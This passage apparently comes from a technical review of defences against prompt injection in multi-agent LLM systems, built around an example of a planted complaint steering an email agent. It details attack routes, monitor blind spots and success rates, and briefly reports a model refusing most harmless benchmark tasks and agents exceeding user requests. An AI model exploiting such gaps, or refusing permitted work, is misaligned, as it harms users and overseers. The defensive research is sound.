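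An agent that loses the source of a claim while summarising is like that gateway. The damage happens inside the agent, and a scan at the next handoff may find only a plausible sentence. The company still needs a check at the email tool, however many handoffs it scans.

The rest of the argument applies less well to agents. A checksum tests whether a copy exactly matches the original, but agents are supposed to change the text they receive. A failed file transfer can start again, but an agent can't unsend an email, so the check has to come before the action. Network faults are also mostly accidental, while an attacker can search for wording that passes the check.

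A deeper difference is who holds the necessary information. Saltzer and colleagues put the check at the ends because only the application there has enough information to perform it completely. The last agent in a chain may have the least information, as the email agent does if it receives only a brief. A check at the email tool fits their argument only if the designer also gives that check the manager's request and the source of the address.

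It is also unclear which parts of an agent system count as the ends. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn designers to identify the ends with care. Clark and Blumenthal, in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, point out that the 1984 paper divides a system into the communications network and "the rest", and does not directly address cases where the rest has its own structure. They discuss servers, which are not strictly part of the network but do not look like ends either. An orchestrator is similar because it interprets and rewrites text instead of only carrying it.

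In *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, Moors emphasises trust as a criterion for choosing between checking locally and checking at the ends. By that criterion, a company that runs all its own agents has some reason to treat them as one system. An agent run by someone else, like the research assistant in Unit 42's demonstration, belongs outside that system.

### When outside text arrives mid-chain

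If every tool result counts as an entry point, the company scans the planted complaint before any agent has reworded it. This is the reply to the main objection to scanning only the edge, which is that outside content can arrive in the middle of a task and agents then rewrite it, so a scan of the manager's request would miss the complaint. The company can also count messages from another company's agents and text retrieved from long-term memory as entry points, and it can treat writing to memory as an action that needs a check.

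This reply still leaves some routes open. *MESA* (2026) lists four ways for hostile content to enter a system of agents: user input, the output of tools or retrieval, a compromised agent, and tampering with the channel between agents. Text introduced in the last two ways may never appear in a tool result. *MESA* notes that authentication can confirm who sent a message and that it arrived intact, but not whether the sender has been compromised.

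Rewriting also removes the first reason for skipping internal scans, because the scanner has never checked the new text. Even unchanged text may need a different classification after a handoff. A complaint that asks the company to write to a certain address may be harmless as a customer's request, and a scanner tuned to avoid false alarms might rightly let it through. In a brief to the email agent, the same sentence is an order. A scanner that checks only the words cannot distinguish the two cases, and Peters-Gill and colleagues produced their leak through this kind of change in the text's role.

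Once an instruction has passed the entry scan, the company depends on the check at the email tool. A rule blocking all outside addresses would stop the leak whatever the agents believed. But if the manager sometimes sends reports to outside addresses, the check must also confirm that the manager named this particular address.

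## The case for checking again at every handoff

Suppose one of the 200 complaints asks the company to send a case file to a certain address. When the records agent reads the complaint, a scanner can reasonably let that sentence through, because it is a customer's words to be summarised and the agent can only read the database. If the orchestrator later copies the sentence into its brief to the email agent, it becomes an instruction to an agent that can send email. The scanner was right to let the records agent read the sentence, but it did not check whether the sentence was safe as an instruction to the email agent. A more accurate scanner at the database would also have let it through.

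### Complete mediation

The view has a precedent in computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer, who later co-wrote the end-to-end paper, and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. To do this, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Under this principle, designers should also be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update remembered results whenever someone's authority changes.

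When later agents rely on a scan done at entry, they are using a remembered result of this kind. If the support manager adds halfway through the task that nothing may leave the company, that result is out of date.

The principle does not quite show that every handoff needs a check. It concerns access to objects, such as customers' contact details, and a company could satisfy it by checking each tool call. It applies to a handoff only because the brief gives the email agent authority to carry out a task on someone's behalf. The requirement to identify the source is also hard to meet, since a handoff message often has no reliable record of where its contents came from.

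### How Claude Code's auto mode checks delegated work

Claude Code's auto mode applies much of this view. A second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and that, over time, they stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

Some actions skip the classifier, including file searches and edits inside the project. Shell commands, web fetches and the start of a subagent normally go to it. According to Anthropic, a user cannot exempt delegation by approving it in advance, because Claude Code suspends such rules when auto mode begins. The classifier then checks work that passes between agents at these points:

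| When | What the classifier reviews | What happens if it flags a problem |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Before a subagent starts | The delegated task | The subagent does not start |
| While the subagent works | Each action that needs review, under the parent session's rules | The action does not run, and the subagent receives the reason |
| When the subagent finishes | Its work and its final report | The parent receives the report with a security warning at the top |
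| When one agent messages another | The message, before delivery | The message never arrives |

Anthropic added the first check because the orchestrator's brief takes the place of the user's message in a subagent's conversation, which makes every task in the brief appear fully authorised. At delegation, the classifier still has the user's actual words and can recognise the task as the orchestrator's own choice. If the complaints system worked this way, the check on the brief to the email agent would compare the address with the support manager's request. No later check before the email could do so, because by the time the email agent called its tool, the brief itself would seem to authorise the address.

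The check on return covers cases where a subagent starts with a harmless task and then reads a planted instruction partway through. The classifier therefore reviews the subagent's whole history of actions as well as its report, whereas Claude Code's scan for imitated control tags looks only at the form of the final message.

Claude Code blocks the work when a delegation is flagged, but only adds a warning when a subagent's return is flagged. This is probably because blocking is less disruptive at delegation, when nothing has happened yet and the orchestrator can look for a safer approach. By the time a subagent returns, it may have worked for hours, and its riskier actions have already passed the classifier one by one. Discarding its report would undo none of them and could leave the orchestrator unaware of what had changed. The orchestrator's own next actions are also still reviewed.

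The drawback is that the warning helps only if a model acts on it. The return check is also lenient when the classifier is unavailable, because Anthropic still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work. By contrast, when Anthropic's server reviews individual actions, Claude Code refuses to run any action that gets no verdict.

Messages between agents are already labelled as not coming from the user. In auto mode, the classifier also reads each message before delivery. Anthropic says it treats a claim of approval that arrives through another agent as untrusted, and that an agent whose action was denied cannot get around the check by passing the action to a teammate. The default rules still allow messages between agents working together in one session, so the review looks for exceptions and does not require evidence that the user authorised every message.

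### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return. Anthropic describes this as the classifier's main defence against prompt injection, because hostile text usually enters through tool results. If a file contains an instruction to upload the user's passwords to an outside site, the classifier never receives that text. It only has to detect that the agent is about to upload passwords and that the user didn't ask for this.

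Anthropic also hides the agent's prose from the classifier, so that a plausible excuse from the agent cannot change its decision. In Anthropic's tests, including both the prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

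This design leaves the classifier without information about where the agent got the details it acts on. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number found in a query from an invented one. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design helps the classifier resist injection.

A separate scan checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious content. An attacker must therefore get past that scan and then lead the agent to propose an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that has not read the attack. Handoffs weaken this separation because a brief is part of a tool call, which the classifier reads. If the orchestrator copies planted text into the brief, as happened in the leak that Peters-Gill and colleagues produced, the classifier reads that text too. The final report can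 carry planted text to the return check in the same way.

### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic reported these results in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
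| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic one and also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

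In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, one user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Consent is also the hardest thing to judge after a handoff, because the receiving agent may have only another agent's account of what the user wanted.

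Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the classifier with human reviewers. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the study may exaggerate how careless developers are, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

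Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

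Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Trajectory Labs separately tested resistance to planted instructions.

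These results measure how well the classifier judges actions, or how well auto mode performs as a whole. They do not show how often the delegation check stops a bad brief or how often an orchestrator heeds a warning on a report. To isolate the effect of the handoff checks, Anthropic would have to run the same delegated tasks with the checks at delegation and return switched off and the checks on individual actions left on.

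An outside test was less favourable to the classifier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and another company's model as the agent. Of 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran in a simpler program without any approval step. The test does not directly measure Anthropic's own set-up, because both the classifier model and the surrounding program differed.

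Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the limits of what the classifier can read. The same command to clean and rebuild a project may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a build file that isn't shown in the command. Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool hid the harm.

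Wu and colleagues did not test handoffs, but one of their comparisons is relevant. When the approving model did not have Caper's report, giving it the full conversation instead of the command alone reduced harmful outcomes on the tasks with hidden harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but raised the share of matching harmless tasks that it wrongly blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. Caper's report of observed effects reduced both kinds of error. The wording of a brief, like that of a command, may not reveal what will follow from it, so a handoff check that reads only the wording will face a similar trade-off.

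### An experiment with scans at every boundary

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested handoff defences separately. They built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 attack routes. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

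They grouped the routes by where the attack entered:

- Three went through the user's input to the orchestrator.
- Four went through the output of tools, such as retrieved documents.
- Four went through messages between agents, for example when a compromised agent put instructions in its answer.
- Three exploited the orchestrator's coordination, for example by making it send work to the wrong agent.

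The agents already had instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy then added four defences, first one at a time and then together. Message signing gives each message a cryptographic signature and a record of its earlier contributors. Sanitising scans every message that enters or leaves an agent. Tool restrictions limit each agent to the tools for its role, and a monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication. The table gives the attack success rate for each arrangement.

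| Defence added | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising at every boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

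Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together lowered the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last row of their table by the number of routes gives 3.2% instead, but either figure is a large improvement. The sanitiser added 12 milliseconds per message and had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

The sanitiser is the closest thing in the experiment to a scan at every handoff, and it made no difference to attacks in messages between agents. It checked that each message fitted the expected structure, used a classifier to separate data from instructions, and limited the message's length. Paul and Nandy do not explain why the figure stayed at 31%, but the classifier's task suggests a reason. An instruction in a tool's output is suspicious because something like a financial filing should contain only data, whereas agents normally send each other instructions. A classifier that blocked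 those instructions would stop the orchestrator from delegating anything, and one that allowed them would let an attacker's instruction through as well. The structural check would not help if the planted sentence was in a field meant for text.

That explanation is incomplete. One of the four routes flooded the orchestrator with text to push its standing instructions out of view. The length limit was meant to prevent this, so it should have lowered the average at least a little. The experiment's attackers also controlled only outside content, so they had to compromise one agent before they could send a message to another. Since sanitising cut attacks through tool output from 43% to 9.5%, it should have left fewer compromised agents to send such messages. The 31% makes most sense if the test began with an agent that was already compromised, in which case it is weak evidence of how often a complete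 attack would succeed.

Signing did far better, at 2.8%, although, like any authentication, it cannot show whether an attacker has misled the sender.

The success rates are also a poor guide to current systems. All three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, come from 2024, and each baseline figure is the highest among the three models. The researchers had refined their attack texts to get past the agents' standing instructions, but did not adapt them to the new defences. Still, telling a legitimate instruction from a planted one by its wording is difficult regardless of the model's age.

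### Checks that take account of each agent's role

A handoff check can avoid that difficulty by testing whether the message suits the two agents involved. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) does this with a written charter for each agent, which states the agent's purpose, the kinds of message it may send and receive, the topics it must avoid and the capabilities it may use. The system compares each message between agents with what the sender may send and what the receiver may accept. In the complaints example, the email agent's charter could prohibit any request to write to someone the manager had not authorised.

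MAS-Guard also runs local scans inside each agent, checking the user's input, tool results, and tool calls that change something. These are roughly the places a company would scan if it checked only the edge of its system. Kachuee and colleagues switched the parts on and off separately, so their experiment comes close to directly comparing edge scans alone with edge and handoff scans together. The table gives attack success rates for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra.

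| Checks switched on | All six benchmarks | ACIArena | AgentLeak | TAMAS |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Local scans | 7.8% | 23.8% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Charter checks on content | 21.7% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Local scans and charter checks | 5.1% | 12.0% | 4.4% | 2.3% |

Local scans provided most of the protection overall, partly because two of the six benchmarks involve only one agent. The best evidence here for checking handoffs is the result on ACIArena, whose 1,000 attack cases test how an attack spreads from one agent to another. Charter checks halved the attack success rate on these cases, while local scans had almost no effect. In one TAMAS case, a task about a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The local scans let the request through, but the charter check blocked it because it went beyond the agent's role.

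Some of the gain may have come from checking messages to and from the user, which the charter checks also cover. A coding agent wrote the charters after reading each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, so they may fit the tests better than a company's charters would fit its daily work. The attacks did not adapt to the defence. The benefit also varied by model. With Grok-4.3 as the agent, 26.6% of the ACIArena attacks still succeeded against the complete system, down from 58.1%. Performance on harmless tasks hardly changed, falling from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

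Kachuee and colleagues also tested simple, fixed checks on which agents may contact each other, what format a message has and what capabilities it involves. These achieved much less, lowering the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4% on their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, calls a fixed structure for every handoff one of the most effective ways to stop failures from spreading. Both can be right, because that guidance is about incorrect output that a later agent accepts by mistake, while a planted instruction can be correctly formatted.

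### Recording what crosses each handoff

A check can also fail because the information it needs was lost at an earlier handoff. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the code around the model record every transfer of text or other state. They cover eight kinds of transfer, including delegation, compaction, writing to memory and taking an action. Each record contains a value calculated from the previous record, so that later tampering can be detected, and the agents cannot edit the log.

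When an agent delegates a task, the record lists the task, the sources of its text, the subagent's permissions and the result the subagent returns. An ordinary program can then confirm that the subagent has no permission its parent lacked and that text from an untrusted source keeps its label. When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the record lists which of the user's rules the summary kept, because summaries often drop them. Checking whether the summary paraphrases a rule needs a model, but a fixed policy then decides whether to block or repair the summary.

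Shah and Kathrotia tested the scheme on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a planted instruction with a false claim about its source or a subagent that exceeded its permissions.

| What the system recorded and checked | Faulty runs caught, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
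| A standard trace of the agents' steps | 28 | 42 |
| Every transfer, with fixed rules | 110 | 0 |
| Every transfer, with model checks as well | 118 | 0 |

The first row shows the risk of checking only the final action. A tool call can look legitimate even when its approval was for an earlier task or the source of its contents is no longer known. The fixed checks took only about 15 microseconds for a typical delegation.

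The near-perfect scores are partly due to the design of the test. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the records meant to expose them, so their scheme could miss a kind of fault they had not thought of. It also assumes that an attacker cannot change the code that writes the log.

The records helped explain failures as well as detect them. With complete records, the researchers could identify the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of faulty runs. Without the links from each piece of text to its source, that share fell to 48.3%.

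## The case for tracking where text came from instead of rescanning it

An address in the brief to the email agent looks the same whether the support manager typed it or a stranger entered it in the complaint form. A scanner that reads only the brief can judge the address only by wording the stranger may have chosen. A program that tracks where the address came from can instead apply a rule, such as letting only the manager name a recipient, however plausible the complaint sounds.

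Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe scanning text for attacks as an arms race in which each new detector prompts new ways to evade it and none offers a guarantee. They favour defences that classify data by its source and limit what each class may influence. On this view, the receiving agent need not rescan text as long as the record of its origin survives the handoff. The company then relies on correct labels wherever text enters and correct rules at every tool that can do harm, rather than on an accurate detector.

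### Taint tracking in the complaints example

Taint tracking marks untrusted data and carries the mark to everything derived from it. In the complaints system it would work like this:

| Text | Where it came from | Mark |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The request, including the recipient | The support manager | Trusted |
| The 200 complaints | The public | Untrusted |
| The records agent's report | The complaints | Untrusted |
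| The summary | The report | Untrusted |
| The body of the email | The summary | Untrusted, which the email tool allows |
| The recipient of the email | The request, or something else | The email tool requires trusted |

The system treats all 200 complaints as untrusted, so nobody has to decide which one is an attack. It can still summarise them and email the result, but it must not take the recipient's address from them. A separate mark for secrecy could stop it from sending customers' contact details to an outside address that the manager had approved for other purposes.

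Marks are hard to carry through a language model. An interpreter can copy a value's mark whenever an ordinary program copies the value, but when a model reads 200 complaints and writes one sentence, nothing in the sentence shows which complaint shaped it. Cai (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, therefore argues that tracking for agents must cover paraphrase, influence on the agent's decisions, and influence that persists through memory, as well as direct copying. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from "influence, not content alone". In a test of 400 scenarios, Cai's tool, NeuroTaint, found substantially more of these flows than FIDES, an earlier labelling system. However, NeuroTaint works offline, so it can explain a leak but not prevent one.

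A system that has to block actions as they happen can more crudely treat everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. This is safe, but the untrusted label spreads quickly. If the orchestrator reads the complaints, all its later briefs are untrusted and the email agent can't act on them. CaMeL avoids this within one agent by separating a planning model from a quarantined model, so that the planning model never reads the complaints.

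### Separate channels for instructions and data

CaMeL's protection failed between agents because the orchestrator's program could paste a tool result into the brief, and the next planning model read the brief as its user's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues close this gap with multi-CaMeL, which splits every call to a subagent into a message and a set of variables. The subagent's planning model reads the message, a plain-language instruction, but does not see the contents of the variables, which are named values. It writes a program that fetches those values at run time.

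In the complaints system, the orchestrator would send the email agent a message such as "email the supplied summary to the supplied recipient", with the summary and the address as variables. The email agent's planning model could then write its program without reading any text from the complaints.

The orchestrator's standing instructions tell it to use the two channels this way, but the protection does not rely on its obedience. The interpreter that runs its program enforces two rules:

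- The message may not depend on the output of any tool. Another agent's answer counts as tool output, so the orchestrator cannot put a report into its next instruction.
- Values sent as variables keep the tags that record their origin and who may read them. A policy on the email tool can then check where an address came from, even if it has passed through several agents.

The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. That plan fixes the wording of every message the agent might send, so each subagent also plans from trusted text alone, as do the agents below it. Replacing each call to a subagent with that subagent's plan gives a single plan for the whole system that isn't influenced by any web page or database record.

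The guarantee depends on the interpreter's tracking, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL does it. In their example, a program starts with a flag indicating that a bank customer is rich and clears it if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the branch that clears the flag. CaMeL updates marks only on the branch the program takes, so the flag never gets a secrecy mark, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this weakness, so an instruction could in some cases depend on a tool result without the interpreter detecting it.

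Peters-Gill and colleagues also define the protocol only for hierarchies in which each agent has a single parent. They leave to later work the further rules needed for agents that message each other as peers, share memory or keep their conversation history between tasks.

### Attack success and lost tasks

On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

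The last 0.2 points are weak evidence by themselves. The reported rates imply about five successes for GPT-4.1 and four for Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 4,745 attacked runs in all. Zero successes in one model's 949 attacked cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. But the improvement is credible because all of those successes involved boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL's first rule prevents by design.

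Garby and colleagues give another reason to be careful with near-zero rates. They examined the 144 attacked cases in AgentDojo's banking tasks, which MultiAgentDojo reuses. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment tool when the user wanted a summary of recent transactions. Any system that plans before it reads untrusted data should stop most of these attacks. Only the other 47 cases test how well the system controls data.

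The loss in completed work is much easier to measure. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed on MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench. AssetOpsBench is a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used the 112 that were possible to complete.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: none | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: none | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
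| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

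Most of the loss in task performance comes from CaMeL itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further loss from multi-CaMeL modest, and it averaged 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench but nearly nine on MultiAgentDojo. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only models that still leaked under individual CaMeL, each lost more than a third of the tasks they could complete under it. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 handled the restrictions better, but multi-CaMeL couldn't make them any safer on this benchmark, because individual CaMeL had already stopped every attack on Fable 5 and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. A company choosing multi-CaMeL for a strong model would be giving up some task performance for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, which may well be worth it if the agents can move money.

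Most failures occurred because an agent had to commit to its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent adds a step when a tool result shows that one is needed, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches it has already written. Some subagents also returned data for a different machine or date range from the one requested, and the parent's program continued with that data.

The same problem can go unnoticed in a completed task. In one published run, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. Multi-CaMeL kept the planted instruction out of the Slack agent's plan, and Peters-Gill and colleagues count the task as completed. But the orchestrator's program already contained the feedback, which praised the "clean design" of a page the system had not yet opened.

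### Steering between planned branches

Under multi-CaMeL, as with a single CaMeL agent, untrusted data can still determine which planned branch runs and supply the values that branch uses. For example, if the plan takes a recipient's address from a complaint, whoever wrote the complaint can choose the recipient without violating control-flow integrity.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Such an agent cannot know in advance what a page will look like, so its plan needs many branches. The paper used 74 attack set-ups designed to push the agent down a harmful branch or corrupt the values it used. The attacks succeeded 67 times (90.5%) against an ordinary agent and 65 times (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for this kind of work. These figures do not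 show how often such branches occur in practice, but planning in advance gave almost no protection where they existed.

Their remedy, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact and which values it may send. It sets these limits before the agent reads any page, and a separate program checks every outgoing request against them. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on harmless tasks. The test did not involve handoffs, but the same kind of limits would suit the email agent, whose only planned branch could be limited to one recipient.

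The limits need a trustworthy source for each value. When a user asked COBRA to ship an order to the saved delivery address, it asked the user to supply the address, because an attacker might have altered the saved one. Of 11 harmless tasks of this kind, the agent completed 10 when a simulated user typed the missing value, but none when the user told it to use the saved record.

Strict rules about data also make CaMeL complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues left these policies off, so their results include only the performance lost by protecting the plan. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 harmless runs, about half as many as without them. They also cite a system built on different technology that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Many ordinary tasks,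 such as paying a bill, involve acting on something an outsider wrote, which strict rules forbid.

In Garby and colleagues' own agent, the plan can declare a particular untrusted value acceptable for a particular use, and this exception stays in the program, where a reviewer can find it. The agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attackers succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs they attacked. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The record of origin was correct, but no label could show that the payment was fraudulent, because the user had authorized the agent to pay whatever the file specified.

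### When the record of origin stops at a trusted tool

Most companies will track origin less thoroughly than this, perhaps by giving each source a trust level. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested how such a scheme handles untrusted text that passes through something the system trusts.

In Singh's simulation, an agent's memory stores a belief, such as which database a project uses, as a set of probabilities. Four trusted observations establish the right answer, and an attacker then adds up to 50 false ones. The memory scores each observation on the channel it came through and on how confident its wording is. It uses the lower score as the weight, so confident wording cannot raise an observation's weight above its channel's score.

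When the attacker's channel had a score of 0.2, even 50 false observations did not change the belief. A single false observation changed it in a memory that relied on wording alone. Singh's scoring model had given confidently phrased falsehoods an average rating of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. The comparison shows why a score that an attacker can influence by choosing words is a poor basis for trust, though it does not show how real attackers would fare, because Singh wrote the falsehoods.

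Singh then sent the same falsehoods through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. The memory gave them the tool's high score, and the attack success rate rose to 100%. When the text kept the low score of its original source, the rate returned to 0%. A records agent can raise trust in the same way as that tool. If the orchestrator trusts the agent's reports because the company runs the agent, it also trusts every complaint they quote as if it came from the company.

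Keeping the low score also penalises people who are telling the truth. When a correct update to an outdated belief arrived through a channel with a score of 0.3, the share of right answers fell from 100% to an average of 54%. The share was 21% where the evidence was noisiest and 88% where conflicts were rare. In the complaints database, a customer reporting a new phone number and an impostor reporting a false one use the same form, so their messages get the same score.

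The results depend on assigning the scores well, since the defence failed once the attacker's channel scored above about 0.55. Singh set the scores by hand, including the low score for text that had passed through the tool, and did not build the tracking that would work out that score. Singh therefore makes a strong case that the mark has to travel with the text, but does not show how reliably a working system could carry it.

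### Signed lists of requirements

Marking untrusted text does not protect the trusted text, which can also be lost or changed as agents pass it along. If the support manager adds that the summary must not name any customer, every brief between the manager and the email tool has to include that requirement unchanged.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to carry requirements across handoffs intact. In their system, an orchestrator reads the user's request and briefs two worker agents, and a merging agent combines the workers' proposals into a decision. The tasks were small and artificial, in areas such as access to computer systems or approval of spending. Each involved choosing three settings that met two mandatory requirements, such as a cap on the sum of two settings.

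The signed version works as follows:

1. The orchestrator lists each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, together with a condition that code can test.
2. Ordinary code removes any item whose quotation does not appear in the request, then signs the list with a key that no model can read.
3. Code checks the signature when the list arrives. If anything has changed, the system stops.
4. Code tests the merging agent's decision against every condition. The agent gets one chance to correct a violation, after which the system refuses to act.

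Chen and colleagues counted an outcome as unsafe if the system carried out a decision that broke any of the user's original requirements. The table gives the share of unsafe outcomes for their main model, Qwen3-8B, on 48 tasks. The structured brief lists the requirements in a fixed format but has no check.

| What happened on the way | Structured brief | Unsigned list, checked by code | Signed list, checked by code |
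| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay shortened the brief | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay rewrote a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| A tool result claimed the user had revised a requirement | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A tool result told the merging agent that a requirement was optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Across the three attacks, unsafe outcomes fell from 69.4% with the structured brief to 9.0% with the signed list. The two right-hand columns show that signing helped only when a relay rewrote a requirement, where it was bound to work because any change breaks the signature. In the two attacks that used misleading tool results, all of the improvement came from testing the decision in code.

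The system became safer by refusing to act, without making more accurate decisions. Without tampering, the signed list and the structured brief each led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, and the signed version refused to act in 39.6%. When a relay had tampered with the list, the signed version refused in 97.9% of runs and completed no task correctly. For a payment, a refusal that a person can investigate is usually better than a wrong payment, but an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work.

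The other two main models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, gained less. Without an attacker, they broke requirements in 2.8% and 8.3% of runs with a structured brief. The signed list raised those rates to 11.1% and 16.7% because the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had written down wrongly. For models that seldom lose a requirement by accident, the only reason to sign the list is to protect against tampering.

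Chen and colleagues also had a language model check the same decisions as the code, but did not act on its verdicts. Of 61 decisions by Qwen3-8B that broke a requirement under the two misleading tool results, the code caught 78.7% and the checking model caught 59.0%. The code also raised far fewer false alarms. The violations it missed were due to errors in the list. When the researchers supplied a perfect list, no unsafe outcomes remained.

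### An attack before the signature

The weak point is therefore the moment when the orchestrator turns the request into a list. Chen and colleagues attacked it by adding one line to the text that the orchestrator read. Depending on the version, the line withdrew a requirement, changed it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The signed list's unsafe outcomes rose in all three main models:

| Model | No attack | Attack before signing | Harmless requests refused by the extra checks |
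| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

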